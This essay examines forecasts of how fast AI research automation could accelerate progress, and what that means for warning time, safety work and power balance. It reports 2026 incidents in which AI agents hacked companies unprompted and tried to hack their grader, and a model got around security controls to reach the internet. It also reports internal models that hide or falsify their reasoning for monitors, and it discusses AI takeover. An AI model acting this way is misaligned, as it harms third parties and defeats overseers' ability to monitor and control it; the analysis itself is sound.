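Forethought's *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, treats training time as a separate possible bottleneck. Large models can take months to train, and even a thousand researchers can't use a model before it is finished. Companies can shorten training by using more chips at once or by training a smaller, weaker model.

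### Forecasts of a few years

Using a compute-centric model, Davidson estimated in 2023 that going from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks would take a median of about three years, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. In the model, AI becomes more capable as effective training computation grows, and this growth speeds up as AI takes over research on software and hardware.

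The most important input is the gap between the two milestones. Davidson's central guess was that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective computation as 20% automation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. With software efficiency also tripling each year, effective computation grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, with no acceleration, a 10,000-fold gap would take 3.6 years to cover, a 10-fold gap eleven months, and a 100-million-fold gap more than seven years. So the length of the takeoff in this kind of model can depend as much on how much harder the last tasks are as on feedback from AI research.

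Davidson and Houlden consider a later and narrower period, which begins once AI can do all AI research. They think there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into one. Even in that case, AI would still pass through intermediate steps, though people would have only a year to deal with a decade's worth of them.

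### Forecasts of a year or less

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes a much shorter sequence, all within 2027. It begins with a "superhuman coder" that makes AI research 5 times as fast. Next comes an AI better than any human researcher, at 25 times the human pace, then a superintelligent researcher at 250 times, and finally general superintelligence at 2,000 times.

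AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how much each milestone would speed up research, then runs a simulation in which that speedup rises gradually from one milestone to the next. It focuses on software because software can change much faster than hardware.

The later steps are so short because AI speeds up research by a larger multiplier at each one. Suppose the next milestone would take people ten years to reach without AI. If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 in equal proportional steps, reaching it takes about one year. If the multiplier rises from 25 to 250, it takes less than two months. But if the first AI only doubles the pace of research and the multiplier rises to 5, it still takes more than three years. The length of the whole sequence therefore depends heavily on these multipliers, and nobody has yet seen a system with a multiplier anywhere near 25.

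The Hinton paper's calculation starts from full automation. As Dong reports it, if *r* stays within the historical range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The paper also estimates that the chips one leading company already has could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with a few thousand people today. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), describes the evidence for this acceleration as preliminary. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* (2026) adds that the authors call the evidence mixed and in some cases indirect, and do not present an explosion as inevitable.

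METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect a shorter stage. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that Anthropic's progress has already crossed the company's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration," which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

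A rough calculation, much simpler than a real forecast, shows how the time could be so short. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose smoothly from 1 to 2 over the twelve months to October 2026, and that each further doubling takes as much progress as that one. Because progress is now faster, the pace rises from 2 to 4 in six months and from 4 to 8 in the next three. It passes 10 less than ten months after October 2026. But if each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last, the pace doubles only once a year, and going from 2 to 10 takes 28 months.

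We can't tell from a single doubling which of these is right. METR was also unsure how large that doubling was and how much of it AI had caused, so Cotra is right to call the extrapolation naive.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, also updated its forecasts after METR's assessment. He thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is somewhat less likely than not in 2027, and presents this as more cautious than the group's own view. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down AI development. He also warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date. The basic model is similarly sensitive, since lowering λ − β from 0.2 to 0.1 nearly doubles the total from 46 months to 90.

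Christiano has moved further. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. According to thezvi, after METR's assessment he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. This is consistent with his argument that a slightly faster-than-human AI comes first, because that argument never guaranteed that such an AI would lead for years.

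### What experts say when asked

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts in a 2025 survey said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a "severe and urgent" risk. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Saying an explosion could happen is a much weaker claim than saying it probably will, and 25 people are too few to represent the field.

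In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computation would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the evidence from Anthropic existed, so they might well give higher figures now.

Clark, whose company has more of that evidence than outsiders do, estimated in May 2026 a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The estimate covers when full automation will begin, but not how quickly progress would go afterwards.

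Observers also disagree about whether AI research will become fully automated. In its report on a July 2025 expert workshop, CSET notes that some see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use. People who hold the second view have little reason to estimate *r*, because they do not expect full automation.

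### Which assumptions turn years into months

This table uses the basic model to compare the main assumptions. It shows how long software progress takes to become ten times as fast as it was when AI took over all the research. The figures leave out limits on chips, training time and software.

| λ − β | *r* (if λ = 1) | Software improvement along the way | Time if the first doubling takes 6 months | Time if the first doubling takes 2 months |
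|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 10 times | 11 months | 4 months |
| 0.47 | 1.9 | 130 times | 19 months | 6 months |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 100,000 times | 42 months | 14 months |
| 0.17 | 1.2 | 1 million times | 49 months | 16 months |

If *r* is 1 or less, progress never becomes ten times as fast without more chips.

The starting speed matters as much as *r* does. At the recent trend of tripling every year, software efficiency doubles in about seven and a half months, so a first doubling of six months would be only slightly faster. For the first doubling to take two months, reaching full automation would have to make research nearly four times as fast. This could happen if AI suddenly gained the last missing skill and a company then put millions of copies to work. If AI instead replaces people one task at a time, much of that fourfold gain will come before full automation, and the intermediate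 stage will have begun earlier.

The most neglected assumption may be that software has enough room to improve. With an *r* of 1.9, software has to improve 130-fold before research becomes ten times as fast, and with an *r* of 1.2 it has to improve a millionfold. Nobody knows how much improvement is left. If software could become only 1,000 times better before reaching its limits, an *r* of 1.2 would make research at most about three times as fast, and probably less, since returns would fall as software approached the limit. Even with AI systems doing all the research, its pace would then stay within a few times where it started until someone built more chips.

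## What follows for warning, safety work and the balance of power?

An intermediate stage gives people time to prepare only if they notice it and act. Christiano expected them to notice, since he predicted in *Takeoff speeds* that AI would push economic growth to something like 50% a year before any far more powerful system arrived. Policymakers would then have a few years to respond, though he thought they could easily fail. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky doubted that governments would do what worried experts wanted. He said Covid alarmed politicians, but they never discussed many of the measures that people in his circle would have taken immediately.

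### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says the agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them.

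KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that similar incidents soon came to light at other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model in August. In September, Google admitted that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after a newspaper asked about it.

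The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. People who expect a gradual takeoff hope for this kind of early warning, in which a weaker system misbehaves while the harm is still small. But the attack came from a few security failures, not from the transformed economy that Christiano described, and world growth has been far below 50% a year. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

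AI companies responded within months. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls to reach the internet. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and on 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

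Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

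These measures would probably add little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with a model from the AI Futures Project, assuming that developers keep to the waiting period throughout takeoff. The estimates are medians from very wide distributions.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
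|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In the same model, Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing down to 85.

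Outsiders can't easily check the delay, either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That is some evidence that the delay is real, but it doesn't verify the dates.

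The US federal government has done less than the companies. In September, the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. State governments have passed most American AI rules so far. After a November report that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models unsafe, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

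Yudkowsky's low expectations of governments have therefore been fairly accurate so far. But Congress has had only a few months since the Hugging Face attack, and it might do more after a worse incident. That would help only if the intermediate stage lasted long enough for Congress to pass a law and regulators to enforce it.

### Learning from weaker systems

Amodei thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them would have taught researchers little about how to prevent later dangers. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn from the models' failures. He believes an extra year or two of this research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

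A forum post called *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest case for a gradual takeoff, without fully endorsing it. Governments usually make rules in response to events, so they need time between the first powerful systems and the most dangerous ones. Ordinary people also need time to adapt. Researchers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, such as GPT-5 for GPT-6. If progress is continuous, the older model is never much weaker than the one it helps to check.

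This plan works only if people can judge the assistant's work. The post argues that checking safety research is much easier than doing it, but a commenter doubts that this will remain true once AI is smarter than the people checking it. A flawed method could then pass every test that people know how to run.

Some safety methods that worked on weaker models may already be failing. Researchers have long monitored reasoning models by reading the steps they write out before they answer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources on the companies' internal debates. They say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that once models are smarter than people, many existing safety methods "go out the window."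 Outsiders can't check these accounts, but monitoring that depends on honest reasoning would be less useful for a model that can fake it.

Small steps are also safer only if people learn from each one. Suppose developers go through ten generations of AI, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 18%, no better than a single leap with that risk. If developers learn enough to halve the risk with each generation, the total falls to about 4%. If each generation is instead a fifth riskier than the last because AI improves faster than safety methods, the total rises to about 42%.

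A gradual path also makes it harder to know where to stop. Before a sudden jump, there might be one obvious decision, such as whether to switch on a new kind of machine. In a gradual takeoff, each model is only slightly more capable than one that has done no great harm, so developers can always justify building the next. Mills reports that some people inside the companies think they can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

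A slow takeoff would probably also bring more competitors, because several companies and countries would have time to build powerful systems. One careless developer could then undo the caution of the rest. The forum post accepts this but argues that an early takeoff would limit the problem, because there are still only a few leading developers and most take the risks seriously. It therefore suggests that using today's systems quickly might be safer than waiting, even if that brings the most powerful AI sooner.

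Part of the reasoning is that a pause can create a "compute overhang," a large supply of chips that developers could suddenly put to use when the pause ends, making progress less gradual than if they had used the chips all along. Another part is that time is more valuable when researchers have stronger systems to study. One commenter guesses that a pause might gain six months now but lose three months later. Another thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for safety research as time before it. On those guesses, the three months lost would be worth 30 months now, more than the six gained. But if later time were worth less than twice as much as time now, the pause would be worthwhile.

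If the intermediate stage has already begun, the argument for moving quickly is weaker, because a pause would give researchers more time with systems worth studying. Amodei and Lifland both want to slow down now, but they disagree about how much time safety work needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States cannot manage this alone because its lead over China is far too short.

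### How much is a six-month lead worth?

People who expect a gradual takeoff often assume that it will keep power balanced, because rivals will be only slightly behind the leader and can unite against it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo challenges this. He assumes for the sake of argument that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he puts the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

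He points out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. He concludes that a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world at several points in the last 300 years, though no country ever had one. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years could give the same advantage.

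Kokotajlo also doubts that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to build its own atomic bomb. A single company may keep secrets more easily than an entire industrial economy did.

A lead can become more valuable when AI speeds up research. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, with one six months ahead, and each laboratory's research becomes ten times faster once it builds a certain AI. The leader has six months at the new speed before its rival builds the same AI, and in that time it makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old speed.

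Now suppose both laboratories get the AI on the same day, perhaps because another company sells it to them. The leader is still ahead by what used to be six months of work, but its rival can now do that work in 18 days.

| Research speed | Leader's advantage if its rival stays six months behind, in years of progress at the old pace | Time its rival needs to reach the leader's current position if both speed up together |
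|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.5 | 6 months |
| 10x | 5 | 18 days |
| 100x | 50 | 2 days |

Kokotajlo's article equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of research at the normal pace, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make it equal to 5 to 50 years. Research would have to be 60 times faster for a six-month lead to equal 30 years.

He later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two laboratories that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If one starts three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead, though the distance between them grows. But if the leading laboratory gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, the cars also have a strong wind pushing them both. The distance between them still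 grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much smaller.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, because rivals that share in general progress will automatically catch up eventually. But he still thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thought a company might not need to defeat a government by force, since it could use AI to gain control of one through lobbying and activism. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but was more doubtful about companies.

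The leads among AI companies in 2026 seem far too small to be decisive. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead." If research moved at twice the old pace, a four-month lead would equal only eight months of progress at the old pace. Research would have to be 90 times faster for that lead to equal 30 years. If four years were enough, as the estimate for nuclear weapons suggested, research would have to be 12 times faster. These thresholds come from rough historical comparisons, so they are not precise warning signs, but they show how faster research could make a lead that looks harmless now dangerous without making it longer.

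The size of its lead also limits how long a cautious developer can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. This is why Amodei opposes a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

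Theft could also end a lead suddenly, since a rival that copied a trained model would not have to repeat the research. Anthropic said it was delaying its next model partly to improve protection against such theft. But stronger security would also make it easier for the leader to stay ahead.

### Steady progress behind closed doors

Companies that keep their best models to themselves can make steady progress look sudden to everyone else. Suppose a laboratory's best model improves by 14 points a year on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which is roughly the recent trend. The public sees steps of a little over one point if the laboratory releases a new model every month, but a single jump of 14 points if it releases nothing for a year. People inside the laboratory see the same gradual improvement in both cases.

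Faster research makes these hidden gains larger. At ten times the old pace, a laboratory that released nothing for a year would hide as much progress as it used to make in ten. If AI Impacts measured only public models, it would count the next release as a moderate discontinuity, even though nothing sudden had happened in the laboratory.

Anthropic's four-month delay with Mythos was a smaller case. If time horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated, they grow by a factor of about 2.5 in four months. Outsiders had some warning this time, because METR published results for a preview version in May.

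By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills's sources. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. People who followed only the public models had little reason to expect either announcement.

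Employees were also debating whether some future models should ever be released. Withholding them would make it harder for criminals to misuse them, but the companies could still use them to build stronger AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Independent evaluators inside the companies could make hidden progress less likely to surprise outsiders. Anthropic committed in September to giving such evaluators access similar to its employees', and OpenAI promised the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the companies have not fully delivered this, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also cannot warn the public about anything the companies will not let them publish, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report.

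Governments could require developers to report on models before using them internally. Amodei proposes requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally, and letting governments block either step if the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports both ideas, though he expects disputes over how to judge the risk. Rules that applied only to public releases would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models behind them.
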